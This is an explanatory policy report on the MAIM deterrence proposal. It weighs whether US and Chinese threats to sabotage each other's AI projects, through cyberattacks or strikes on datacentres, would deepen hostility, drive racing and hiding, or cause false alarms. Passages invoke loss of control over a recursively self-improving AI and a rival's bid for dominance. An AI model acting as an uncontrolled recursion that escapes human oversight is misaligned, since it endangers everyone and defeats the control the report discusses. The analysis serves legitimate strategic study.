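# Does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction Worsen US–China Hostility?

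## What is MAIM, and what does it ask of the United States and China?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states developing advanced AI. Each state threatens to sabotage any rival AI project that looks like an attempt to gain overwhelming power, and each refrains from such an attempt because it expects to be sabotaged in turn. Critics argue that making this threat publicly would deepen distrust between the United States and China and give both reasons to race and to hide and fortify their AI projects.

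Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, when the paper came out in March 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other non-state groups) and competitiveness (which includes making more AI chips at home). Beijing would hear all three together. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece that Hendrycks and Schmidt published in TIME the same week as the paper, calls for a credible threat of sabotage alongside tighter chip export controls and closer surveillance of adversaries'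 AI programmes.

### The argument

The argument for MAIM starts with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state builds it well ahead of everyone else and keeps control of it, that state has a supply of scientists and engineers that no other country can match. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put less weight on any particular superweapon than on the speed at which such a state could field one breakthrough after another. They think this advantage might even undo a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the state loses control, the AI endangers everybody, including the state's allies. Rivals are therefore in danger either way, and promises do little to help. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes.

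A country threatens its rivals when it bids for dominance, meaning that it tries to gain an AI lead large enough to put them at its mercy. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that no country would win by reaching some AI milestone a week before its rival, and that China would probably be safe if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones.

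A state that sees such a bid coming will try to stop it. The *TIME* piece argues that Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres if China were ahead and close to superintelligence, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would do the same if the United States were ahead. On this view, sabotage is feasible because large AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja point to billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, lax security at most laboratories, and a fragile supply chain for the best chips. Other writers doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. If it would, a government that knows its own projects are vulnerable has little reason to make the bid, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They regard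 MAIM as the default, which states will reach whether or not anyone designs it.

### Deterrence, assurance and the security dilemma

The argument's vocabulary comes from Cold War strategy. In *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, the strategic historian Lawrence Freedman describes deterrence as A persuading B not to take some step by convincing B that it would probably lose more than it gained. A can threaten to hurt B afterwards, which is deterrence by punishment, or make sure that B gains nothing from the step, which is deterrence by denial.

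MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, meaning that a state has little reason to pursue superintelligence if it expects its rival to wreck the project. But it also has elements of deterrence by punishment. The *TIME* piece warns that destabilising projects "will provoke retaliation", and a missile strike on a datacentre does the victim much more harm than the loss of one training run.

A threat must also come with a promise not to punish an adversary that complies. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* lists the adversary's belief in that promise among the conditions of a working deterrent. This condition is usually called assurance, and without it the adversary gains nothing by complying. The security dilemma makes assurance difficult. When one state takes steps for its own safety, another feels less safe and responds in kind, because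 it cannot be sure what the first state's weapons are for. An American cyber unit trained to disable Chinese datacentres only in an emergency would look to Beijing much like one trained to disable them whenever Washington pleased.

### The ladder and the red line

A maiming attack is any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible moves on an escalation ladder, from least to most severe: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on datacentres, and hostilities that spread well beyond AI. The lower steps are meant partly as signals. A state can use a small act of disruption to show that it objects to what its rival is doing, while leaving the rival time to reconsider. Delaney expects China to proceed this way, using cyberattacks and minor sabotage long before anything worse.

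Strategists have hoped before that governments could control escalation. Freedman recounts that "escalation" at first had a tragic meaning, that any serious fighting between the superpowers, however limited at the start, would soon become total war. In the 1960s, theorists recast it as a ladder that governments could climb in stages, putting the burden of the next and riskier step on the other side. Even then, he writes, people found it much easier to imagine matters getting out of hand. No one has tested whether governments would find it easier to stop escalating in a conflict over AI.

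*Superintelligence Strategy* favours "intelligence recursion" as the trigger for carrying out the threat of sabotage. The term means fully autonomous AI research, in which many AIs design the next generation of AI, as distinct from research in which AI assists human scientists. In the paper's example, the owner of an AI that can do the work of a first-rate AI researcher makes 10,000 copies and runs them around the clock. If this makes research only ten times faster, a decade of progress fits into a year.

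Even a small head start could become alarming once recursion begins. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States, and cited this as a reason to doubt that either would gain a commanding lead. But at ten times the old pace, a country that began recursion six months before its rival would complete five years' worth of research before the rival started. Human oversight would also be weakest during recursion, so rivals would face both of the original dangers, a dominant competitor and an AI that nobody controls.

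The line may not be clear enough to deter anyone. Delaney calls it fuzzy and continuous, and worries that a state could edge forward in steps each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with a vague line. They point out that American generals have said a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. They add that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and object. The comparison with the grid supports their case less than they suggest, because everyone can see a national blackout, while the shift from assisted to autonomous research happens inside a laboratory. A foreign government would have to infer that shift from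 whatever its spies could gather.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which any nuclear exchange would be catastrophic for both sides and neither could win. MAD depends on second-strike capability, which means that each side can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, largely because it has submarines that an enemy cannot reliably find. Because the retaliation comes after an attack, a country that does not attack has, in principle, no reason to fear the other side's missiles.

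Under MAIM, by contrast, a state uses force before its rival succeeds, while the rival's project is still under construction and has hurt no one. Hendrycks and Khoja make this point and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less reassuring than the one with the Cold War balance, since relations between the United States and Iran are far from calm.

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, visible attacks, certain attribution and a retaliatory force that survives. They judged four of the seven missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja object that Wildeford and Delaney are judging a preemptive scheme by the standards of a retaliatory one. They are right about two of the features. A state that plans to disrupt a project in advance does not need a retaliatory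 force that survives, and the prospect of sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. But their objection does not apply to red lines and visibility, which preemption needs at least as much as retaliation does, because the attacker must decide based on a forecast. A defender of the proposal, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that poor visibility and uncertainty about whether attacks would work make MAIM less stable than MAD.

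MAIM also differs from MAD because the AI projects themselves must remain open to attack, whereas MAD leaves cities exposed and keeps the weapons safe. A state that fortifies, disperses or conceals its AI projects therefore weakens the whole arrangement. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect MAIM to last as long as MAD has. They want it to hold for some years, until states can move to a regime based on verification.

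### Keeping the standoff calm

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep MAIM from escalating into war. They want each side's readiness to sabotage the other's AI projects to be common knowledge, so that no leader gambles on the other doing nothing or mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They also want datacentres built in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

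MAIM also calls for states not to fortify their AI projects. If a government hardens its projects against attack, its rival loses the milder options and must either give in or use heavier force. Delaney goes further, arguing that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want developers to reach the top tier of cybersecurity, because a rival that can monitor a project and disrupt it by cyberattack has less need of missiles. This is hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation part of the strategy, which, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary, requires developers to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) like classified intelligence. Satisfying both would mean keeping terrorists out of a laboratory while leaving it open to a foreign intelligence service, which may be possible but is a strange requirement to give engineers.

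Inspections are meant to replace some of the spying over time. Hendrycks and Khoja mention technical checks on chip locations and AI-assisted datacentre inspections. They say the simplest versions of MAIM need no treaty, while the more stable ones need both verification and enforcement. Finally, states should distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services. This distinction provides the proposal's assurance that a country running chatbots, medical tools and factory software should have no reason to expect an attack if it does not attempt a recursion.

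In principle, MAIM asks the same of the United States and China. Each must be able to sabotage the other's AI projects, say what would provoke it to do so, and live under the same threat. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, points out that the regime also limits a state's own AI development. In practice, the burden depends on which country is ahead. If the United States leads, it has more to give up and China has a stronger motive for sabotage, which is why Wildeford and Delaney cast China as the attacker. Hendrycks and Schmidt, writing for American readers in *TIME*, began with the case in which China leads and the United States makes the threats.

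### A forecast and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the paper predicted MAIM or advocated it, and the defender who replied to them admitted that the paper could have been clearer. In a later review, Delaney found both claims in it. Descriptive MAIM is the claim that states will deter each other by sabotage, and normative MAIM is the claim that they should preserve and stabilise that condition.

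To assess the descriptive claim, Delaney assumes the United States is in the lead and breaks the argument into three premises. He estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, about a 60% chance that China would then launch attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and about a 60% chance that Washington would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 25%. The estimates are one researcher's judgement. The 25% would include a series of damaging attacks that ended in an American retreat, which involves more conflict than ordinary deterrence and is far from the quiet standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

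The normative claim is not a call for sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues deny in an appendix that they advocate attacks. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article describes the aim as keeping AI projects mutually vulnerable even as technology makes them easier to scatter or conceal. Someone could accept the forecast and still reject this advice. In the alternative that Wildeford and Delaney sketch, the United States hardens its datacentres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any maiming attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM if the two sides have failed to coordinate on red lines and escalation ladders. Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without a long slowdown, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

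## Does the threat add hostility, or only describe hostility that already exists?

About a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, three strategists at RAND, an American policy research institute, published a critique titled *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI development "unilateral and coercive".

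Training a large AI model is an ordinary commercial activity, and American companies do it too. Under a declared policy of sabotage, Washington would announce that it might attack such a project in China before the project had harmed anyone, and American officials would decide when. China would have no say in the threshold for an attack and nowhere to appeal. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The TIME piece describes MAIM as a framework designed "to maintain strategic advantage" and to restrict the ambitions of rivals. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably conclude that the United States meant to keep its lead by force and that its talk of mutual vulnerability was insincere.

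The objection is that a government makes bad relations worse by publishing such a doctrine.

### Is the race to blame?

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Rehman and colleagues worry about attacks launched too early on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold worries about sudden jumps in capability that catch a rival off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers, but argue that even without MAIM, intelligence agencies would spy on foreign AI developers and military cyber units would prepare attacks on foreign datacentres, because that is their job "even in low-stakes situations".

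This is a good defence of descriptive MAIM. If two governments are going to sabotage each other's projects regardless, the person who points this out has not caused their hostility. But normative MAIM is advice to governments, and judging it means comparing a race in which they announce the doctrine with the same race in which they do not. The danger common to both cases does not affect the comparison.

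Without a shared escalation ladder and some agreement on red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja expect "unstructured preemption", in which each side attacks whenever it gets frightened enough. They argue that announcing the rules should make this less likely. They may be right, but their argument assumes that a declaration changes how states behave. A declaration that can calm a rival by making attacks more predictable can also alarm it by making attacks seem more likely.

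The answer depends largely on whether Beijing already sees superintelligence as a matter of survival. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. But in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that experts there see no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They reportedly regard the competition as gradual, and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. If so, Chinese leaders without an existing fear of superintelligence would learn from an American threat that Washington considered it worth attacking over, and some would presumably start to wonder why. Mazarr is summarising other people's reports, though, and he allows that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change Chinese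 minds.

### Being able to sabotage, preparing to, and saying so

A state may be able to sabotage a rival's AI projects, may prepare to do so, and may publicly declare that it will. The objection is much stronger against some of these than others.

Describing what each country could do to the other's AI projects adds almost no hostility, because both governments already know about these abilities. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues note that one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

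Preparation is a harder case. Some of it would happen anyway, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but the proposal calls for more. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a larger arsenal of cyberattacks for use against AI projects, and the *TIME* piece recommends that the United States expand its cyberattack capabilities. The objection applies to whatever the doctrine adds, particularly if the other side discovers it. Hendrycks and colleagues also class preparing cyberattacks on datacentres as a "tame" problem, meaning one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success, but class defining thresholds and signalling intent as "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and never finally solved. A government that followed all of this advice would probably have the weapons ready long before it had worked out how to reassure others about them.

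The objection is strongest against a public declaration. A government that has threatened its rival in public looks weak if it does not follow through, and the rival looks weak if it complies, so a public threat may make compliance harder. Wildeford and Delaney argue that if Washington negotiated under a Chinese threat of sabotage, opponents at home could portray this as "giving in to blackmail". Chinese leaders would likewise not want to be seen halting a national project on American orders.

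Staying silent is also risky, because a rival that does not know where the line is may cross it by accident. But governments can tell each other privately where the line is. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who writes of the paper as "we" and so is presumably one of its three authors, suggests developing red lines through official and unofficial talks and confidence-building measures. A private warning would give Beijing much the same information and let it step back without losing face. Beijing might also find a private warning easier to dismiss as a bluff, because a government loses less by backing away from a threat it made in private. Even so, the critics have a much weaker case against this version of MAIM than against the one in *TIME*, which says the United States "must make clear" that destabilising projects will bring retaliation.

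Mazarr proposes that the two governments instead formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He concedes that they trust each other too little for such promises to do much by themselves. Suspicious governments probably discount reassuring statements and believe threatening ones, so an American threat would lose more goodwill than an American promise would gain. This is a reason not to declare MAIM, but it also means that Mazarr's pledge would do little to build goodwill.

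Mazarr calls his plan "less provocative" than MAIM, and it probably is, but other parts of it would also worry a Chinese planner. He wants the United States to gather as much intelligence as possible on Chinese AI programmes, to hide, disperse and harden its own AI infrastructure, and to guarantee that it can retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict, and aims to avoid disrupting American progress.

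### A change of wording

The content of a declaration would matter as much as whether a government made one, and the summary of *Superintelligence Strategy* changed on this point. The executive summary that Hendrycks (2025) posted in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* at the launch in March 2025 said that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the version of the paper dated 14 April 2025, the corresponding sentence says that states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence".

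The attack is now a threat with a stated purpose. The change from "competing" to "destabilizing" matters even more to whether the threat adds hostility. Nearly every serious Chinese AI project competes with American ones, so under the first wording a Chinese company could avoid becoming a target only by giving up. The later wording adds an assurance that the company can keep competing without being targeted, provided it avoids whatever counts as destabilizing.

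But the revision did not change the doctrine, since milder and harsher wordings appeared both before and after it. The *TIME* piece, from the same week as the launch, already spoke of threatening sabotage and of destabilising projects, while the Center for AI Safety's newsletter said rivals would "threaten or employ preventive sabotage". The April version still says in a later chapter that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". A government that adopted MAIM would have to choose between these wordings, and Beijing would study the choice closely.

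### Open readiness and secret attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues want readiness for sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also recommend cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion, because these can badly disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps the attacker hide the sabotage.

The two recommendations do not strictly contradict each other. A state could be open about its readiness to sabotage but secretive about its methods, just as the United States is open about having submarines armed with nuclear missiles but keeps their locations secret.

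When a state acts on the threat, early sabotage is also supposed to serve as a warning, but a Chinese laboratory that mistakes sabotage for a batch of faulty chips learns nothing about American red lines. Mistaking faulty chips for sabotage is worse, because China could end up blaming the United States for attacks that never took place. Once Washington has announced that it is ready to sabotage Chinese projects, engineers in China have grounds to suspect it whenever a training run fails. Hostility can grow without proof of who was responsible, just as deterrence can work without it. Secrecy keeps diplomatic fallout low only while the victim has no obvious suspect, and a public declaration makes the United States the obvious suspect.

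### The claim of self-defence

Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the phrase "unilateral and coercive", saying that it "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while the state threatening sabotage is trying to preserve a balance of power. They think the threat could be proportionate and justifiable, given what a successful bid for dominance could do to rival states.

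This answers a slightly different charge. "Unilateral and coercive" describes how the threat works, and a threat can be both and still be justified. Any deterrent threat is coercive because it uses the prospect of harm to change what someone does. This one is also unilateral as long as each state decides alone when the other has gone too far.

MAIM goes further than deterrence in one respect. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of a maiming attack gives states leverage to demand transparency from rivals, including inspections. Strategists call this compellence, which means using a threat to make someone act rather than refrain. Compellence is usually harder to accept than deterrence because the target visibly gives in. A demand to open one's laboratories or have them sabotaged is coercive, even if the inspections would leave both countries safer.

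The claim of self-defence also depends on the rival actually making a bid for dominance. If American intelligence wrongly concluded that China was making one, the attack would be aggression, even if the mistake was sincere. A state that is racing may also have its own claim of self-defence. *Superintelligence Strategy* explains competition between states as arising "not from a desire for dominance but from the necessity of safeguarding national interests". On that account, China might begin an intelligence recursion because it feared that the United States was about to. Beijing would then see American sabotage as an attack on a defensive measure, and each government could sincerely say that it was protecting itself from the other. A government may be entitled to make the threat in self-defence, but that gives the threatened government no reason to resent it less.

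In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this to show how fear of a rising rival pushes states towards preventive action. But China went on to build its bomb and the United States learned to live with it, so the episode also suggests that a danger which seems to justify a preventive attack may turn out to be bearable.

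### Will norms shift?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now treat AI training as a normal, legitimate activity and regard missile strikes on datacentres as "beyond the pale". They argue that for MAIM to hold, governments would have to reverse this view and see a frontier training run or a very large datacentre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change as security officials grasp the stakes. They say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

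Norms can certainly change that much, but the change is still a forecast. A government that announced the doctrine before it happened would look like the aggressor under present norms. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it seems. Mutual assured destruction required each superpower to tolerate being vulnerable, but not to accept the other's right to attack its weapons programmes in peacetime. MAIM would require something closer to accepting that right.

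A new norm would also apply to the country that promoted it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, on what automated research could achieve. If Washington persuaded the world that a recursion justifies sabotage, it would also give Beijing a justification for attacking American datacentres. Supporters of MAIM can accept this because the vulnerability is supposed to be mutual, but an American president seems less likely to accept it.

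The norm would also change how states interpret ordinary precautions. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its projects, dismisses demands for transparency and continues despite intermediate escalations, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. At present, a company that guards its datacentre well is seen as careful, not hostile. The commenter who wrote the longer reply to Wildeford and Delaney could imagine governments one day treating hardening and concealment as an act of war, but agreed that this would reverse the status quo. Until that happened, each side would start to count as hostile some things the other did only to protect itself.

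### The Manhattan Project comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues make an argument much like their critics' against a rival proposal. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues picture the project gathering AI chips and leading researchers in a desert compound that satellites could easily spot. They argue that China would respond, and that the project would risk "prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions".

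In one outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues sketch, the United States outpaces China and keeps control of a recursion, but gets neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. Global power shifts little, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. They therefore accept that an American bid for superintelligence can seriously damage relations even when it barely alters the balance of power, because of what it reveals about American intentions. A declared threat of sabotage also reveals intentions, so Beijing is unlikely to ignore it.

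A MAIM threat differs from a Manhattan Project in an important way, because it is conditional. China can avoid sabotage by not bidding for dominance, and the United States is supposed to live under the same restriction. A Manhattan Project aims at a monopoly, and if it succeeds, China is at America's mercy however it has behaved. A critical forum post, *Superintelligence Strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, quotes Hendrycks as saying in an interview that he did not see the paper as "very hawkish" and was not advocating an attempt to topple China. He said the paper in some ways made fun of people who hope to take over the world by building a superintelligence.

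But Beijing would have to believe in that restriction. After crippling China's best AI projects, the United States could stop and preserve the balance, or it could continue alone and win the monopoly that the Manhattan Project was meant to achieve. Wildeford and Delaney observe that Washington may not want to give up a potential bid for dominance. To show that it intended to stop, Washington would have to accept verifiable limits on its own companies' plans for recursion when it issued the threat. Without those limits, Chinese officials could reasonably see the sabotage and the race as two parts of the same American plan.

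## Would a threatened rival slow down, or would it race, hide and fortify?

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two models of how states respond to threats. In the deterrence model, the rival is bent on expansion and looking for weakness, so a firm threat restrains it. In the spiral model, the rival acts from fear. A threat confirms that fear, so the rival arms itself, which the first state takes as proof of hostile intentions. A policy that works in one model does harm in the other, and a government cannot easily tell which kind of rival it faces.

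MAIM suits an expansionist rival, because its purpose is to deter a bid for dominance. But Hendrycks and colleagues also think that states compete mainly to protect themselves, which is how the rival behaves in the spiral model. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites Jervis on the security dilemma and notes that it is especially bad when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. AI has this problem. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. A large Chinese training run could reflect either a bid for dominance or a fear of being dominated.

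### Racing to get past the threat

Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat would stop anyone. A state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as it would from sabotage, and the loss is certain, whereas a state that races loses its programme only if the sabotage succeeds. The threat could also give a state a reason to race because, according to Mazarr, a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent the attack altogether.

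David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, expects sabotage to do little more than delay AI development. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts the run. He doubts that delay alone would deter a state that hoped for world dominance or feared a rival's. Deterring such a state would then require threats against targets outside AI, which would move MAIM from denial towards punishment and make uncontrolled escalation more likely.

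Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race, because each new act of sabotage shows that state its rivals are willing to go further. If the threat is tied specifically to intelligence recursion, the racing state also has a reason to choose less risky methods. In practice, they do not believe a state expecting this response would bid for dominance at all costs.

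Whether a threatened state would slow down depends largely on how much it would have to give up. If it must abandon all advanced AI, complying would hurt it about as much as sabotage would, as Rehman and colleagues say. If it only has to give up recursion, it keeps its chips, researchers and commercial AI, some of which it could lose in a serious attack. The objection is therefore weaker against a narrow red line. But Abecassis thinks that waiting until a rival has deployed automated researchers leaves almost no margin for error. He would draw the line earlier, at advanced chipmaking or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. Spies could monitor that line more easily, but China would have to give up far more to comply.

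The threatened state may also not have been racing in the first place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that a country that races may convince its rival that it must race too, and so cause the race it feared. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches capable humans across cognitive tasks.) They did not think a race was under way when they wrote, and cited research that found no good public evidence that China was pursuing one. But they count deterrence among the ways to keep a rival from racing. They could not determine whether a deterrence regime or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

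### Hiding and hardening

A state that expects sabotage can make itself difficult to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney sketched an alternative to MAIM for the United States based on this idea, and one attraction was that it "retains the option of decisive US victory". Critics of MAIM expect much the same response from Beijing, and Chinese strategists would probably think of it themselves.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, one of Rehman's co-authors, sets out three ways a state can avert an attack on its AI project. It can protect the project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the potential attacker, for instance by being transparent or sharing technology. The American alternative combines protection with the threat of retaliation but leaves out reassurance.

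One of Hendrycks and Khoja's two answers is that hardening against attack takes money and time that a racing state could have spent on research, so the threat slows the state down even if nobody carries it out. This seems right, at least for a while. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a security scale, and that no quick fix would get them to level four or five within a few months.

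Their other answer, that hardening reveals aggressive intentions, is much less convincing, because a frightened state has as much reason to harden its datacentres as an aggressive one. A government that treated hardening as confirmation of aggression would make the mistake that drives Jervis's spiral.

Hardening may be more dangerous if it succeeds than if it fails, because it could leave a rival with only missiles as a threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that advanced projects could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix their own security flaws. They also imagine a state that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular datacentre, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. The state might consider firing on the datacentre to uphold deterrence.

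### False alarms

Concealment makes such mistakes more likely, but they could happen without it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold argues that the two governments cannot watch each other's AI development well enough for MAIM to be stable. In his example, American intelligence sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that it is surging ahead. Washington activates its sabotage plans, but the chips were for a nationwide cloud computing service. The opposite mistake is to miss a real breakthrough, such as a powerful new model design, until the rival has superintelligence. A government that thinks missing a breakthrough would be fatal will accept many false alarms to avoid it.

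Arnold gives several reasons to expect poor visibility into a rival's AI progress. Chips and datacentres are relatively easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts. There are also many laboratories to watch, some with several sites. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories are less secure and an authoritarian state faces fewer limits on counterintelligence at home. If he is right, the United States would have worse information and might be more prone to false alarms, although it helps that Chinese companies often publish their models.

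Each government would also know the other was watching. Arnold describes a spiral in which one side expects its rival to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough, and concludes that it should attack first. The other side can reason the same way, which adds to the pressure on both. Rehman and colleagues warned of scrutiny "verging on paranoia" and, in a passage that Mazarr quotes, of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This can happen even if neither side is close to superintelligence, as long as one believes the other might be.

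Spying can also cause trouble, because an agent who can measure a laboratory's progress can often steal its secrets too. In the longer defence of MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, a commenter suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. On that view, theft could even be stabilising. But the victim would have lost one of its most valuable assets to a rival that claimed only to be monitoring it. It would presumably become more secretive, which would make another false alarm more likely.

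Hendrycks and Khoja blame poor visibility on the race itself. They also defend vague red lines, arguing that laws use words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. As a military example, Delaney says that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that incursions would go unpunished.

A Russian pilot can avoid the risk entirely by staying out of NATO airspace, but an AI developer has no equivalent way to avoid it. Abecassis notes that a model trained to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research. A Chinese company could therefore approach the red line just by improving its products. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague, but the start of a recursion is also hard to see from abroad.

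### Threats before inspections

Inspections would help with this, but Abecassis argues that the plan to get them by threatening sabotage is circular, because without inspections the threatening state cannot tell when its rival has crossed the line.

Abecassis reaches this point by checking MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The threatening state must have the ability and the will to act, and the threatened cost must outweigh what the rival stands to gain. Finally, the rival must respond to costs and benefits. He thinks MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions but is weakest on the red line. One way out of the circle would be to threaten assets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI. He doubts that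 states would submit to such blackmail, and says that any transparency won by coercion would need the utmost scrutiny.

Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, argue that deterrence gives states the strong reason they need to build verification systems quickly. They add that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. On this view, the United States and China could begin with rough threats based on what their spies can see, use those threats to obtain limited inspections, and then agree on more precise limits.

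This answers the charge of circularity, because a government can see something even without inspections. But it means that the threats come years before a government can aim them properly, and a frightened rival might refuse inspectors because it had been threatened, since a list of where it keeps its AI chips could also be used to target them. Beijing would be willing to hand over such a list if it were confident that the United States would not attack a country that complied, but Abecassis's seven conditions leave this out.

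### When restraint pays

An example with numbers invented for this report shows why that confidence matters. Suppose a state can race or hold back. Let *s* be the chance that a rival sabotages it if it races, and *q* the chance that a rival attacks or overtakes it even if it holds back. Racing is worth 60 points without sabotage and 80 fewer with it, so it is worth 60 − 80*s* on average. Holding back is worth 40 points if the state stays safe and 80 fewer if a rival attacks or overtakes it, so it is worth 40 − 80*q* on average. Holding back is better only if *s* exceeds *q* by more than 0.25.

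| Situation | *s* | *q* | Value of racing | Value of restraint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak threat | 0.10 | 0.05 | 52 | 36 | Race |
| Strong threat, restraint is safe | 0.50 | 0.05 | 20 | 36 | Hold back |
| Strong threat, restraint is unsafe | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20 | 8 | Race |
| Strong threat, projects hardened | 0.25 | 0.05 | 40 | 36 | Race |

A stronger threat makes the state hold back if holding back is safe. If the same threat convinces the state that it may be attacked or overtaken even if it holds back, it races again, although sabotage is as likely as before. The state also races again if it hardens its programme, because hardening halves the chance that sabotage succeeds. Rehman and colleagues object, in effect, that restraint is worth no more than a sabotaged programme, which scores −20 points. In that case, racing would be better unless sabotage were certain.

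So a threat must come with assurances, which are difficult to give. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into the specifications of its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and finds it hard to imagine any promise that would bind a country once it had achieved dominance. China would have to give assurances too. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own.

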